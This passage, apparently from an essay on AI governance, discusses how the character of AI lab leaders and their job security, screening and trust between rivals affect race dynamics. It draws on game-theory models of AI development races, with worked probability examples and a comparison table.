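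*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, takes up an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise in their own paper, that many advances came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have needed more defiance because they demanded so much conformity. In the AI industry, a rule could require laboratories to defer before deploying a system but leave their employees free to warn the public.

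These remedies need some moral motivation. A developer that defers gives up power over a decision it could have made alone, and an egoist who expects to profit has no reason to do that unless there is a penalty for refusing. Someone who cares about the common good has a reason to defer, but only if they accept that their own judgement might be the faulty one.

### Leaders who can lose their jobs

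A chief executive who slows down may lose the support of the board or investors, and a president may lose an election. If five leaders agree to hold back and each has a 5% chance per year of losing office, the chance that all five are still in office after three years is 46%. Whoever removes a leader for being too slow will probably look for a faster successor.

Competition for office may also favour malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann note that psychopathy and narcissism can help someone negotiate, motivate employees or win public approval, so a company or party may benefit from a leader who endangers everybody else. Some voters seem to like ruthless leaders. Choosing leaders by lottery would at least ensure that malevolent people were no more common in office than in the population. Political instability favours malevolent leaders even more, because people who are reluctant to betray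 or kill their rivals are at a disadvantage. A close AI race could have a similar but milder effect if boards come to see scruples as a weakness.

Greater job security would help conscientious leaders slow down, but it would also protect malevolent ones. It therefore makes the most sense after careful screening, which would have to be better than any test now available.

Removing a leader can fail too, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to follow him out. Founders are also difficult to screen, because nobody hired them and so no board could investigate them first, as it could with a later chief executive.

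An altruistic leader who expects to lose office might do more good by signing a binding agreement than by slowing down one company. A successor could end the slowdown immediately, but an agreement with inspections and penalties would still bind them.

### Whether a rival could tell

Changing a leader in secret affects only one side's decisions. A rival who doesn't know about the change will still expect the old behaviour. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a selfish player cooperates only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other player will.

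Leaders have judged each other badly in the past. Althaus and Baumann recall that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but he did not think he was making the same mistake about Stalin. Harry Truman thought that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Some of these statements may have been diplomacy. But dictators often present themselves as selfless, so appearing to have good character is poor evidence of having it.

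To illustrate what a test could add, suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a new leader is trustworthy and will hold back, and that otherwise the leader will race.

| What the rival learns | Rival's confidence that the leader will hold back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The leader promises restraint, as all trustworthy leaders and 90% of others would | 53% |
| The leader passes a test that 95% of trustworthy leaders and 20% of others pass | 83% |
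| The same, but there is an even chance that the leader's side would report a pass whatever the result | 62% |

The promise achieves almost nothing. A reliable test raises the rival's confidence above two-thirds, so even a selfish rival would cooperate. If the rival suspects the other side of faking the result, its confidence stays too low. An American company would have trouble persuading Beijing with a personality test it had commissioned, and a Chinese company would have just as much trouble persuading Washington.

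Outsiders can usually check a laboratory's actions more easily than its leader's character. Embedded evaluators can look at training runs and safety work, and their findings remain useful when the leader changes. Character matters more for what evaluators cannot see, such as whether a leader is planning to break an agreement.

### Where a changed leader would matter most

The strongest case for these proposals is that removing one malevolent person can do more than making several decent people kinder. Suppose that four leaders each have a 2% chance of defecting and a fifth has a 35% chance. The chance that at least one defects is 40%. Reducing the first four leaders' chances to zero would lower it only to 35%, while replacing the fifth with someone who has a 10% chance of defecting would lower it to 17%.

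A malevolent leader can also make decent rivals race. In one example from Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI expects to lose 4 and the other expects to lose 10, while both get 0 if nobody deploys. A spiteful player that counts half of its rival's loss as its own gain values deploying first at −4 + 5 = 1, so it deploys even if it is sure that the rival would wait. A decent rival that understands this tries to deploy first, because waiting would not prevent deployment. With an ordinary egoist in the spiteful player's place, both sides could wait if each expected the other to.

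Making a decent leader more altruistic can be enough to end a race in some models too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose that two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and that a catastrophe would be three times as bad for each as winning would be good. Two selfish states could end up either racing or pausing. A state with an altruism weight of 1/2 pauses whatever its rival does. By the paper's formulas, a selfish rival then does better to pause as well if it is at least 48% sure that the other state will pause. Changing one leader could therefore end this race, but only if the rival had some reason to believe that the leader had changed.

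The models disagree about whose character matters most.

| Model | Where a changed leader would matter most | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | On both sides at once | An egoist can exploit a lone altruist |
| 2013 race model, with capabilities known | At the team in second place, whose hostility limits how safe the leader can be | In a dead heat, both teams must lose their hostility |
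| Tan's race to deploy | Where a leader thinks the rival is safer, or would deploy even if nobody else did | Altruism short of perfect does not stop a player that is sure its rival will deploy and thinks both equally safe |
| Abraham and colleagues | On both sides at once | A country sure that its rival will accelerate does so too |
| Roussel and colleagues | In either state, if a catastrophe would be bad enough | A state that pauses must still have a chance of winning |
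| Katzke and Futerman | In a state whose leader wants to dominate others | States that want only security need little trust to hold back |
| Fudenberg and Koh | At the firm in front, which creates the danger by getting ahead of safety knowledge | If the danger to the firms is small, the leader must care about outsiders |
| Han and colleagues | At developers whom many others copy | Concern for other developers helps only at intermediate levels of risk |

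Nobody knows which model fits best, so it would be unwise to improve the decision-makers at only the leading laboratory or only the second-place one. The case for screening out malevolent candidates depends less on the choice of model, because few of these races get safer when a player enjoys its rival's losses.

A leader with a good reputation may also be able to make agreements that others cannot. Althaus and Baumann point out that Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and rose within the same political system, but did far less harm. A rival with good evidence of such a difference between leaders could accept weaker guarantees, so the two sides could reach an agreement sooner. Both sides would still want inspections, since either leader might leave office before the agreement achieved its purpose.

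How much screening could achieve depends on whether malevolence is a large part of the problem. Althaus and Baumann themselves attribute many of the world's biggest problems mostly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination. If the current leaders of the AI race are ordinary people who distrust each other, even a perfect test for malevolence would not remove any of them.
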